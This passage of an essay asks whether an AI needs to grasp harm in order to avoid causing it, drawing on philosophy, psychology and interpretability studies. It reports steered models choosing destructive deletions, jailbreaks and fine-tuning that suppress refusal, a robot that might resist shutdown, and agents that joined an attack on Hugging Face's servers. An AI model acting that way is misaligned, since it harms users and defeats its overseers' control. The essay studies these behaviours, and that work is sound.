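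Mørch suspects that this reply works rather well against Kahane. Calling pain bad may express a resolve to avoid it rather than describe anything, and the burn gives the newcomer that resolve. Mørch's own argument is instead about discovering why people actually try to avoid pain. Mørch imagines that Maya, who has never felt pain or heard that people avoid it, steps on a nail. She can immediately predict, without observing anyone, that she and everyone else will try to avoid this feeling.

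Even if Mørch is right about Maya, an assistant that feels nothing can reach the same prediction more slowly. It can read about burns or watch cooks reach for oven gloves, and learn that people avoid being burned. It would then know *that* pain is bad for people and roughly how hard they work to avoid each kind, without knowing *what it is like*. Keeping peanuts away from the guest seems to require only the first sort of knowledge. Knowing what a pain is like would matter more if nobody had ever described that pain or shown how much they minded it.

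A new way of grasping an old fact can change what someone does. Mørch discusses an example by the philosopher John Perry, who follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag. When he realises that the bag is in his own trolley, he stops searching and deals with it, although "John Perry is making a mess" had been true all along. But Mørch points out that the realisation changes what he does only because he already wanted not to make a mess. Similarly, a newcomer who didn't care about other people might learn from her burn what the guest would feel, and still serve the satay.

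Atiq, in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, argues that the indifferent person still lacks some knowledge, namely acquaintance with other people's suffering, which means direct awareness of it rather than belief in truths about it. Atiq claims that anyone who had this acquaintance would necessarily be motivated to relieve the suffering. But Atiq accepts that nobody can be directly acquainted with anyone else's suffering, and that empathic distress only approximates such acquaintance. By this standard, even a surgeon who once broke her own leg isn't acquainted with her patient's pain. She has a better approximation than a machine would, but both have to infer what the patient feels from evidence.

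It is also unclear whether the feeling of pain is enough to make it bad. Some patients with pain asymbolia report feeling pain but having no inclination to avoid it. If the newcomer had this condition, she might learn from the burn what pain is like without learning why anyone objects to it. Kahane, in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, accepts for the sake of argument that pain is bad only when somebody dislikes it, but holds that its badness could still be due to how it feels.

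### People born unable to feel pain

Some people are born unable to feel pain, so psychologists can partly test whether someone can understand suffering they have never felt. In *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) compared twelve people with this condition to healthy controls. Participants rated how painful situations described in words would be, judged pain from facial expressions, and rated video clips of people hurting themselves without seeing or hearing their reactions.

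The patients rated the described situations much as the controls did, and they recognised pain in faces about as well. Their ratings of the video clips were lower and more variable, and the injuries upset them less. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave the clips higher ratings, but this was not true of the controls.

One would expect this pattern if personal experience mainly fills in for missing evidence. An observer can judge a lot about how much it hurt from a grimace or the words "I shut my finger in the car door". A silent film of the finger and the door gives less evidence of the pain, but most viewers can remember something similar. A kitchen assistant with no such memories might therefore do well with a guest who is visibly in pain and worse with one who hasn't yet reacted.

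Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron (2009) followed this with a brain-imaging study, *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?*. Thirteen patients and thirteen controls looked at pictures of body parts in painful situations and of faces in pain. The pictures activated the anterior mid-cingulate cortex and the anterior insula in both groups, according to *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in physicians. Researchers had linked these regions both to feeling pain and to seeing it in others. The patients' empathy scores correlated with activity in regions along the brain's midline. With so few patients, that correlation deserves less weight than the overlap between the groups.

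According to *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, when people born without a limb see pictures of pain in the corresponding limb, the pictures activate only brain regions that serve emotional empathy, such as the anterior insula. The article suggests that higher-level thinking can produce empathic distress when the viewer has no bodily sensation to draw on.

So people can recognise a kind of pain they have never had. But these patients had presumably been frightened, bereaved and humiliated like anyone else, and a child who doesn't notice a hot stove has to be told a great deal about what burns do. In the argument's terms, they had modelled harm thoroughly, mostly through instruction. Their results therefore support premise (3) as it stands over the stricter version that requires first-hand pain. Since all of them had felt something, the results don't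 show what a being that had never felt anything would understand.

### Rats that have been shocked

Nobody can explain electric shocks to a rat, so personal experience might matter more for rats. In *Emotional Reactions of Rats to the Pain of Others* (1959), Russell Church trained rats to press a lever for food and then shocked a rat next to them. Rats that had never been shocked pressed the lever a little less, but soon got used to their neighbour's distress. Rats that had been shocked themselves slowed down more, especially those whose shocks had coincided with another rat's.

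The importance of timing suggests that rats treat another rat's squeals as an alarm. If the squeals have always preceded a shock to its own feet, a rat can respond to them without taking any interest in the rat that is squealing.

In *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats* (2011), Atsak, Orre and colleagues separated being shocked from watching another rat be shocked. Some rats first received four one-second shocks while alone. Two days later, in a chamber with different walls, lighting and smells, each rat watched through a perforated screen as a cage-mate received five longer shocks. Other witnesses had no shocks beforehand. In other pairs, a plastic sheet protected the cage-mate from the shocks while the apparatus made the same noises. Each group had 11 to 15 rats.

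Witnesses that had received shocks themselves froze far more than any other group when their cage-mates froze. Inexperienced witnesses didn't freeze significantly more than they had before the shocks began. Experienced witnesses also spent more time near the screen, which would be odd if they were only reacting to an alarm.

The shocked rats also froze more when an experienced rat was watching, so the experienced witnesses saw more distress. Atsak and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the difference, because how much one rat in those pairs froze didn't predict how much the other did. In addition, the experienced witnesses were already freezing after the first shock, whereas the shocked rats' behaviour differed between the groups only after the second.

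Atsak and colleagues propose that a rat in pain hears and smells its own reactions, so similar sounds and smells from another rat later bring back part of that state. Sanders, Mayford and Jeste (2013), in *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice*, found the same dependence on experience in mice, which froze at another's shocks only if they had received similar ones the day before. But other researchers have seen inexperienced mice freeze too, and Atsak and colleagues suggest that their inexperienced rats might have frozen if the shocks had been stronger or more frequent.

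These experiments measure fear, not recognition of harm to someone else. A rat may freeze only because it is worried about itself, or may notice that something is wrong with its cage-mate without freezing. Keysers and Gazzola (2023), in *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, review evidence that such responses depend on brain regions central to human empathy, but accept that there is no direct way to know how the responses feel to a rodent. At most, the experiments show that an animal without language can connect another's distress to its own past. People with congenital insensitivity to pain can make a similar connection through what others have told them.

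### A harm without a name

People can also suffer a harm they have no concept for. *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), by the philosopher Miranda Fricker, discusses Carmita Wood, who worked in a laboratory at Cornell University in the 1970s. A senior scientist there repeatedly brushed against her breasts, and after a Christmas party he cornered her in a lift and kissed her. Wood began taking the stairs. She developed back and neck pains and asked for a transfer, and when it didn't come through, she resigned.

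Then she applied for unemployment benefits, and an investigator asked why she had left after eight years. Wood was ashamed and didn't know how to describe what had happened. She said her reasons were personal, and the office turned down her claim. Later, she and other women at Cornell compared their experiences, found that nearly all had a similar story, and settled on the name "sexual harassment".

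Fricker calls Wood's predicament a hermeneutical injustice. People suffer this injustice when they are at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of their experience because shared concepts have a gap, left there because people like them had little say in forming those concepts. The scientist lacked the concept too, so he didn't properly understand how he was treating her either. Wood lost the benefits because of her ignorance, while he lost nothing because of his.

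Wood could recognise some of the harm without the concept. She knew that she wanted to avoid the lift and whom she was avoiding. She couldn't easily explain the harm to someone filling in a form, or see that strangers had suffered the same kind of harm. Rebecca Mason (2011) has questioned whether women like Wood lacked even that understanding. She argues that they may have understood their experiences well enough among themselves, and that the gap was in what institutions would listen to.

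A system trained only on that office's records would conclude that Wood left for personal reasons. More records from the same period wouldn't help much, since other women in her position would probably appear under the same heading. A system with data on what Wood *did* would have better evidence. If a woman climbs the stairs every day to avoid one colleague, the system could infer that she is avoiding something bad for her, even if it had no word for it. It might need data on many such women to show that the problem wasn't peculiar to her.

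This seems to weaken premise (2) if the premise requires a single, ready-made concept of harm, but not if a looser representation is enough. A person can avoid a particular lift without any general category. To recognise the next case, with a different man in a different building, she needs to see what the cases have in common, whether or not she has a name for it.

### Machines that something can happen to

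Some researchers think a machine will never understand suffering just by reading about other people's troubles. *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), by Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, proposes building robots that have something to lose. Living things must keep their temperature, energy and other conditions within a narrow range, a process called homeostasis, and Man and Damasio think feelings are how an organism experiences the state of its own body. A robot made of soft materials that can tear, with sensors throughout, could monitor its condition in a similar way. Its states would then be good or bad for the robot itself, which might give it a reason to care about what it does.

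A robot that looks after itself won't necessarily look after anyone else. Man and Damasio would therefore link its feelings to those of others, so that it fares badly when they do. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) develop this idea in *Preventing Antisocial Robots*. They object that existing work on artificial empathy focuses on inferring people's feelings and showing suitable reactions. They think a machine that does both without being affected itself resembles a sociopath, and that preventing this requires artificial vulnerability.

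People with congenital insensitivity to pain are a problem for the strongest form of this claim, because they respond to injuries that they could never have felt. They are vulnerable in many other ways, so a defender can reply that understanding requires some vulnerability, though not the particular kind at stake. On that weaker claim, it is hard to say how much vulnerability a robot would need.

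A second objection is that sharing feelings may be a poor way to decide whom to help. Paul Bloom argues for this in *Against Empathy* (2016), where empathy means feeling what other people feel, as opposed to understanding their feelings or caring about them. He compares it to a spotlight that picks out people who are nearby, attractive or similar to us and leaves everyone else in the dark. He cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which volunteers heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment to make her more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children whose need was greater or who had waited longer. About three-quarters of those told to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with about a third of those told to stay objective.

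Bloom's other worry is about numbers. If a faulty vaccine makes one child seriously ill, her suffering is easy to share, but nobody can yet identify the children who would die if the programme stopped. Since harm depends on a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, much of it falls on people like these, and a robot that could respond only to feelings it shared would miss them.

Empathy may still be useful as a source of information. Batson's volunteers already knew that Sheri was suffering, and the problem was how much weight they gave it. Bloom himself wants people to be compassionate and to reason about how. But this work counts against relying mainly on shared feeling to keep a machine from doing harm.

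Vulnerability also gives a machine interests that can conflict with ours. A robot that fares badly when its battery runs down has a motive to compete for the charger and perhaps to resist anyone who wants to switch it off. If the design succeeded completely, it would create something that can suffer. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) argues that this risk justifies a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it.

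### Emotion concepts in language models

Language models have no bodies, but they have read a great deal about what people with bodies go through. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for what Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, had learned about emotions from such reading. The model wrote stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and the researchers recorded its internal activity as it read them. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over the relevant stories and subtracted the average over the other stories. The result was a direction in the model's internal activity for that emotion, which they could measure in other conversations or strengthen artificially, which is called steering.

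*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises findings that related emotions have similar directions, and that steering with these directions changes the model's preferences and how often it misbehaves. The directions for the current speaker's emotions overlap with those from stories about other people. If that is right, the model uses much of the same machinery for its own side of the conversation as for a character in a book.

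Word statistics alone could explain part of this evidence. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story test with twelve emotions but used static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averaging the vectors for all the words in a story identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing, even though the stories weren't allowed to name the emotion. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) separated pain from pleasure perfectly at a model's first layer, before the model had done much processing. Reading an emotion from a model's activity therefore doesn't prove that the model has more than good statistics about words. The steering results are harder to explain this way, because they show that the directions influence what the model does.

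*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises a different doubt. People describe frightening situations in the language of fear, so a direction labelled "fear" may track the kind of situation rather than an emotion. The distinction matters a great deal for whether Claude has emotions, but less for recognising harm, because a kitchen assistant that reliably detects that someone is in danger has most of what it needs in either case.

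### A pain direction, and what it responds to

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, wrote sentences that implied physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, and compared them with sentences about fear, anger, bad news, harmless bodily sensations and nothing in particular. In all 25 models they tested, from five families, they found a direction that separated pain from the rest. It was there even in models that had only been pretrained, so it probably comes from the pretraining text.

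The controls included injuries described as painless, much like those of someone with congenital insensitivity to pain. These scored well below painful events on the pain direction but above the other controls. So the direction tracks pain more closely than physical damage, though it doesn't separate the two completely.

Next they gave the models 420 short conversations and measured each one against that model's average, in standard deviations.

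| | Pain direction | Fear direction |
|---|---|---|
| User insults, rejects or threatens the model | +0.43 | +0.16 |
| User is suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 |

Neutral conversations scored −0.35 on the pain direction, and conversations with suffering users scored lower. The lowest score, −1.43, came from users in physical pain, such as a migraine or a broken arm. Rewriting insults so that users aimed them at themselves ("I'm an idiot" instead of "You're an idiot") sharply lowered the pain score, even though the words hardly changed. Static word vectors didn't reproduce the gap between harm to the model and suffering in the user, so this result isn't open to quite the same objection as the story test.

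These figures would count against the idea that understanding others' suffering means reliving one's own if the pain direction were the model's equivalent of first-hand pain. A user's distress shows up mainly in the directions for fear and negative emotion, while the pain direction moves the opposite way. But Tagliabue and colleagues took their readings just before the model replied, and they acknowledge that the pain direction might represent the pain of whoever is speaking rather than the model's own.

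They then steered three Qwen models with the pain direction and let them choose between buttons. Depending on the test, a button might delete a user's photos or wipe the weights of another model or of the model itself. Unsteered models pressed such buttons in at most 5% of trials, while steered models pressed them in 51–94%. Steered models did so even when they were offered nothing for it. When told to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, the steered 32-billion-parameter model chose the harmful one 94% of the time, though its accuracy on factual questions hardly changed. The researchers interpret this more as a breakdown in harm avoidance than as an attempt to escape pain.

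This is not a fair test of the robots that Man and Damasio have in mind, because nobody had linked the models' states to anyone else's welfare, and the researchers had first trained the models to stop answering that an AI doesn't feel pain. Still, increasing these models' capacity for something like pain made them more destructive, which should discourage anyone who hopes that such a capacity will make machines gentler.

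### What the measurements leave open about feeling

None of these experiments detects feeling, as most of the researchers acknowledge. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts and act on them, not that they experience emotions as people do. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) casts doubt on even a functional comparison with human emotion. In animals, an emotion reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation all at once, whereas Claude's emotion representations adjust its output without any such reorganisation.

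Asking a model about its state doesn't reliably reveal that state. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) activated the pain direction in three models and asked them about their state. Qwen2.5-32B didn't name pain in any of 2,880 trials, and the other two hardly ever did so more often than their altered text would explain. Yet a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could tell the pain state from sadness with at least 98% accuracy at the point where the model gave its report, so the models had information about the state that they didn't use when answering.

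After a little extra training, the two smaller models learned to report the injected pain on every new task they were given. The models that Tagliabue and colleagues used at first almost always denied feeling pain, a habit that also came from training. Since developers can train a model to make either report, neither is much evidence about whether the model feels anything.

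## Knowing about harm, caring about it, and innocence

Even under the argument against ignorance, a system may know that a dish will hurt a guest and serve it anyway, whether or not it feels anything. How far someone can know about harm without caring about it is an old question about people, and the usual test case is psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness, shallow emotion and a lack of remorse. People born unable to feel pain can still be upset by other people's injuries, while people with psychopathy feel pain themselves but seem hardly moved by other people's pain.

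### Rules that a teacher cannot suspend

If a teacher announces that talking in class is allowed, most children will agree that it is fine, but if she announces that hitting is allowed, most will say it is still wrong. Psychologists call talking in class a conventional transgression and hitting a moral one. Children usually draw this distinction from about the age of three.

In 1995, the psychologist James Blair used this distinction to test what psychopaths understand about wrongdoing. He compared ten psychopathic patients with ten others in British high-security hospitals. Each patient heard stories about children who broke rules, and said whether each act was permissible, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. The comparison group distinguished moral transgressions from conventional ones, but the psychopathic patients on the whole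 did not. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

Blair had expected them to treat hitting like talking in class, as something a teacher could permit. Instead, they tended to say that talking in class would be wrong even with permission. He suggested that they wanted to show they had learned the rules, which would make sense for people who hoped to be released.

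Blair explained the underlying deficit in terms of a reflex he called the violence inhibition mechanism. Some animals break off an attack when the loser signals submission. A dog, for instance, may stop biting a rival that bares its throat. Blair proposed that people respond similarly to a sad face or the sound of crying, which makes them stop what they are doing. The reflex doesn't require a concept of harm. A toddler who lets go of another child's hair when she screams doesn't have to think that the other child is worse off than she would otherwise have been.

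Children also learn through this reflex. If screams regularly follow hair-pulling, the thought of pulling hair begins to trigger the withdrawal, and the act comes to feel bad in a way that talking in class doesn't. A child who lacks the reflex hears adults forbid both acts but never acquires the feeling that distinguishes them. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* describes a prominent theory of this kind, in which emotional deficits stop people from learning to avoid acts that distress others.

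A kitchen assistant with such a reflex would avoid some harm without recognising any. It would stop pouring hot soup if a guest yelped. But it would still serve satay to a guest with a peanut allergy, because she shows no distress until she eats it, and it would do nothing for a guest who falls ill the next morning. If the allergic guest choked, the assistant might leave the room, since leaving, like helping her, would end the distressing sounds. To avoid serving the satay, it would have to connect the dish with somebody's distress, and on Blair's account it could learn that connection only from cases in which somebody was distressed. His theory therefore gives premise (3) some support, even though the reflex itself is innate.

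### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Later studies make Blair's result harder to interpret. If his patients were trying to look good, their answers may be poor evidence of what they understood. Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove that incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They asked 109 imprisoned offenders to sort transgressions and told them that exactly half were moral wrongs, so nobody could look reformed by calling everything a moral wrong. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but offenders who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse, and more intelligent offenders did better.

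*Psychopaths and blame* argues that telling the offenders how many transgressions belonged in each category made the task easier, because a clever person can sort them by noticing how other people use the words. It also points out that any concept that applies because of some underlying facts is independent of authority, not just moral concepts. A head chef can decide whether cooks must wear hats, but not whether peanuts are safe for a particular guest. An assistant that knew immunology could therefore answer correctly that a peanut satay would still be dangerous to her if the chef permitted it, even if the assistant gave her life no importance.

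In 2010, Cima and colleagues had reached the bolder conclusion that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. They gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. In one, participants had to say whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. All three groups were more willing to harm someone from a distance than with their own hands, and the groups did not differ significantly. The psychopathic offenders did seem emotionally flat, since a stressful task raised the stress hormone cortisol in the other groups but did not significantly raise it in them.

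That conclusion goes beyond the data. With only 14 psychopathic offenders, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In 8 of the 11 dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, these offenders were on average more willing to cause it, and in four of them the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. Cima and colleagues also asked "Would you do it?", which is about what someone would do, not whether it is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* separates the two and finds what its title states. If that result is correct, psychopathic people should have stood out on the question Cima and colleagues asked, but the study found that they didn't.

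Trolley dilemmas may also be a poor test, since people can answer them from abstract principles. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* makes this objection and reports a study in which members of the public answered separate questions about frightening people and physically hurting them. Psychopathic traits did affect some of the judgements.

*Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that tried to measure knowledge of society's rules separately from personal standards. Some participants said whether they themselves found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people high in psychopathy simply misunderstand society's rules, psychopathy scores should be related to both kinds of answer in the same way. If they understand the rules but don't share them, the scores should be related mainly to answers about their own views.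 The results suggest that both explanations apply.

Researchers therefore still disagree about whether psychopathy impairs moral knowledge or only motivation. *Rational, emotional, or both?* sets out the motivational view, on which psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but have too little drive to act accordingly. The answer matters less for the kitchen assistant than one might expect, because ordinary people already show that someone can correctly judge an act to be wrong and do it anyway, as when they tell a lie they are ashamed of. Psychopathy might add a case of someone who understands harm fully and has *never* cared about it, but the evidence doesn't settle whether anyone fits that description.

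### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger made the corresponding argument about machines in "The genie knows, but doesn't care", a 2013 LessWrong post. He was replying to people who thought that an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would also understand what its makers wanted. One of them, Richard Loosemore, discussed an AI that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that a machine too confused to see this mistake would be too confused to threaten anyone.

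Bensinger accepts that the machine would see the mistake. But its understanding of people is part of its picture of the world, and its goals determine how it uses that picture. Suppose a host tells a brilliant assistant to get as many plates emptied as it can. The assistant knows the host wouldn't want it to serve satay to the guest with the peanut allergy. It serves her the satay anyway, because it cares about empty plates and she likes peanut sauce enough to finish hers.

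Bensinger argues that programmers who try to solve this problem by telling the machine to do what people mean have to build in that instruction before the machine is clever enough to interpret it. If they get it slightly wrong, the machine may later work out exactly what they intended and how appalled they would be, but nothing in its goals would make it act on what it learned.

Language models learn a great deal about what people mean during pretraining, before developers start to shape their behaviour, so developers can train them away from harm without defining it in code. This weakens Bensinger's point about timing but does not close the gap between understanding and motivation. It is also an argument against keeping models ignorant of harm. Post-training can teach a model to avoid harmful actions using a distinction it has already learned, whereas a model with no representation of harm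 would have to form one from whatever examples post-training supplied.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a similar gap in the internal activity of language models. They studied three open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, all trained to refuse harmful requests. They read each model's activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token after it, just before the model begins its reply.

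Zhao and colleagues infer that the model encodes harmfulness mainly at the end of the request and refusal just before the reply. The most informative evidence came from requests that the models handled wrongly. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activity at the end of the request mostly resembled its activity for other harmful requests. By the end of the formatting tokens that follow the request, its activity resembled that for harmless requests it had accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern.

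They then extracted one direction in the model's activity for harmfulness and another for refusal. Strengthening either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3 the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. To distinguish the two effects, the researchers added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". "No" is the right answer for a harmless request, but a model might also say it when refusing. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made the model switch to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

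Training can also change whether a model refuses harmful requests without much changing whether it recognises them as harmful. When the researchers trained models on between 50 and 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, the models started to comply with new ones, but the harmfulness reading for those requests hardly changed. Some jailbreaks similarly suppressed the refusal signal while the model still registered the request as harmful. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness reading as well, so it seems to have misled the model about the harm.

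The gap was less clear when the models accepted harmful requests without a jailbreak. The reading classified 94% of these requests as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. In those two models, many of the failures may have been failures to recognise harm. These percentages depend on the cut-off between a harmful reading and a harmless one, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not be the best.

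These findings are only about representation. The harmfulness direction separates requests that researchers had labelled harmful from the rest. A model might make that distinction because training taught it which requests to treat with suspicion, without representing that anyone would be worse off. We also can't tell from the direction whether a model that refuses does so for the victim's sake.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR. They found that here too, agents acted against their own judgement, joining the attack even though they recognised it as unethical and outside their task.

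### Aristotle and Milton on innocence

Knowing about harm guarantees little, but a system that has no bad thoughts to act on may still do harm. Aristotle discusses a similar case in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he says that some people seem to be brave, just or self-controlled from birth. He calls this natural virtue and thinks that children and animals can have it, but that without understanding it is plainly hurtful. He compares it to "a strong body which moves without sight", which may stumble badly. Virtue in the strict sense also requires practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about what is good for oneself and other people.

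Aristotle's comparison implies that an innocent agent becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. An assistant that runs one kitchen can serve satay to one allergic guest, but an assistant that runs a hospital chain's kitchens can serve it to thousands of allergic patients. Aristotle's account of cleverness also describes Bensinger's genie. He defines cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, and considers it admirable if the goal is noble and mere villainy if it isn't.

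The children Aristotle describes have one advantage over the ignorant assistant, because they are at least inclined towards something good. The nearest thing the assistant has to natural virtue is the wish to please guests that it picked up from the successful dinners, but that wish is also why it serves the satay.

John Milton objected to innocence because it is untested. His *Areopagitica* (1644) opposed a law that required authors to get a licence before printing a book. "I cannot praise a fugitive and cloistered virtue", he wrote, meaning the virtue of someone who never confronts vice. He argued that people need to know about vice to be virtuous, and that reading bad books is one of the safer ways to learn about it. On that view, a developer should be slow to filter a model's training data.

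Milton conflates two claims that need separate assessment in the kitchen example. The first is that a person who doesn't know what vice offers hasn't chosen to do without it. This seems right, and it means that the ignorant assistant deserves no credit for not poisoning anyone. The second is that virtue needs trial. For the assistant's makers, a trial matters mainly as evidence. If a guest has offered it a fortune to poison her husband and it declined, they have some reason to trust it, whereas an assistant that has never received such an offer may get its first from someone capable of carrying out the murder. But passing the test needn't have made the assistant any better, and some tests do damage. Avoiding temptation needn't make someone less virtuous, as when a recovering alcoholic stays out of pubs.

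### Virtues that require not knowing

In *The Virtues of Ignorance*, the philosopher Julia Driver (1989) defends the opposite view, that some virtues require a person not to know something. Her main example is modesty, which she thinks requires a person to underrate herself, though only to a limited degree. Einstein would have been modest if he had thought himself a great physicist but not the greatest of the twentieth century. If he had known exactly how good he was and played it down, his modesty would have been false. *Are there Virtues of Ignorance?* (2009), a blog post that doubts Driver's account, notes that the account is meant to explain why "I am modest" sounds odd. In a later chapter with the same title as her article, Driver also lists blind charity (a disposition not to see other people's faults), impulsive courage, and certain kinds of trust and forgiveness.

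*A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* (2020) sets out the theory behind these examples. For Driver, a trait is a virtue if and only if it systematically does other people more good than harm. Modesty qualifies because it prevents envy and rivalry. By this standard, whether the ignorant assistant is good depends on whom it works for. If none of its guests has an allergy and murderers keep asking it for advice, its ignorance does good. If it cooks for the public, and some of them are allergic to peanuts, its ignorance probably does more harm than good. Whether the assistant is good is then much the same question as whether it is safe.

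The article's objection is that the missing knowledge is either valuable or trivial. Driver had pointed out that there was nothing bad about her not knowing the names and addresses of the people walking past her office. But such trivial ignorance is compatible with all the understanding Aristotle requires, so it isn't a counterexample to his view. If the missing knowledge is valuable, as when a healthy person believes she is unhealthy, lacking it doesn't look like a virtue.

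One could reply that valuable knowledge can still make people worse, as when a woman learns how beautiful she is and becomes vain. According to the article, we would then have to avoid correcting modest people, but we do try to persuade a gifted student that she is cleverer than she thinks.

Asking whether we would correct someone's ignorance is a useful test for cooks too. Anybody would tell a cook that peanuts could kill her guest, but few would tell her which poison is tasteless and leaves no trace. Her ignorance of the poison is ignorance of a means of harm, and nobody at the table is worse off for it. If Driver's idea applies to cooks at all, it applies to this kind of ignorance.

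### The cook who has never thought of poisoning anyone

This description fits two very different cooks. The first is fond of her guests, so poisoning them has never occurred to her. If somebody suggested it, she would be horrified and could explain why. She is good, and as safe as her knowledge of food allows. She would be no better if she considered poison every evening and decided against it, so Milton asks too much of her.

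The other cook is the assistant that doesn't know that guests can be harmed. It has never poisoned anyone, but it has never refused to either, and it would stir in a powder that a murderer handed it. It would be strange to blame the assistant, since it bears no ill will, though one could blame the company that kept it ignorant. Yet it isn't good in the way the fond cook is. She treats her guests' suffering as a reason in itself not to serve a dish, and the assistant can't do that because it doesn't represent their suffering. It is safe only while somebody else keeps dangerous things out of its reach.

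Caring about harm therefore seems to require a concept of it, at least in a loose sense. But having the concept is not enough, and the models that Zhao and colleagues retrained are clearer evidence of this than the research on psychopaths.

A defender of innocence can accept all this and still prefer the ignorant assistant. Somebody who wants to hurt people has to know what hurts them, so an assistant that can't represent harm can't aim at it. It can only blunder into it, and it has no reason to conceal its blunders. Suppose an ignorant assistant seriously harms somebody at 20 dinners in every 1,000. One that understands harm and cares about it does so at 1 dinner in 1,000, and one that understands harm and is malicious does so at 500. If *q* is the probability that an assistant with the concept turns out to be malicious, the expected number of harmful dinners in 1,000 is

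(1 − q) × 1 + q × 500 = 1 + 499q

This exceeds 20 when *q* is above about 3.8%. The figures are invented, but a company that can't tell what its assistant cares about might reasonably choose one that does harm through ignorance, particularly if training on harmful material itself makes malice more likely. The case for this choice weakens as the assistant gains power, because its mistakes then hurt more people. It weakens further if a malicious assistant can work out how to do harm without being taught.

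The defender might also hope to teach the assistant what harm is and why it matters without teaching it how to cause harm. That would work for the tasteless poison, which no legitimate recipe needs, but it can't work for the peanuts, because the assistant can't learn what to keep away from this guest without learning what would kill her.

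## What happens when harmful text is removed from training data

Filtering harmful text out of training data in effect tests premise (3), that a system comes to represent harm only by modelling cases of it. If the premise is right, a model trained on less of this text should be worse at recognising harm. Longpre and colleagues found something like this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Removing toxic text (roughly, hateful or abusive language) from pretraining data made their models produce less of it, but also made them worse at identifying it and at most kinds of question answering.

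### A measured dose of 4chan

Few people now use a model straight after pretraining, so the effect of filtering on later training also matters. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* describes an experiment on this with Olmo-1B, a small open language model with about a billion parameters. The researchers trained every version on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, a collection of already filtered web pages. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum they treated as almost completely toxic, in proportions from 0% to 25%, and trained two models on each mixture.

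The more 4chan text the models were trained on, the better they identified toxic statements in ToxiGen, a test set about 13 demographic groups. A moderate amount also improved their general knowledge. That may be partly because the 4chan posts were added to the clean pages, which gave these models more training text overall.

To find out whether the models also represented toxicity better, the researchers compared the model trained on no 4chan data with the one trained on the most. They trained a probe to detect toxicity from each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 4chan data. The more useful difference was that this model had more heads from which a probe could detect toxicity well. The researchers also looked up the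 50 tokens closest to each model's direction for toxicity. About six were toxic in the model trained without 4chan data and eleven in the other.

The clean model therefore had a representation of toxicity, though a poorer one. C4 still contains some toxic text, so the experiment compares models trained on a little of it with models trained on a lot.

### Why a rare concept is hard to steer

The researchers' explanation is that a model has more features to represent than it has dimensions to represent them in, so the directions for different features overlap. They measure a feature's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other feature:

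E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here *v(i)* is the direction for feature *i*, scaled to length 1. The measure is 0 if *v(i)* is at right angles to all the other directions and 1 if it points the same way as one of them or exactly the opposite way.

Suppose a kitchen assistant has a direction for "dangerous to this guest" that overlaps by 0.8 with its direction for "strongly flavoured". If its makers push its activity one unit away from danger, they also push it 0.8 units away from flavour, and the food becomes bland. With an overlap of 0.4, the same push would move it only 0.4 units away from flavour. If the assistant had rarely come across danger, little in its training would have separated the two directions.

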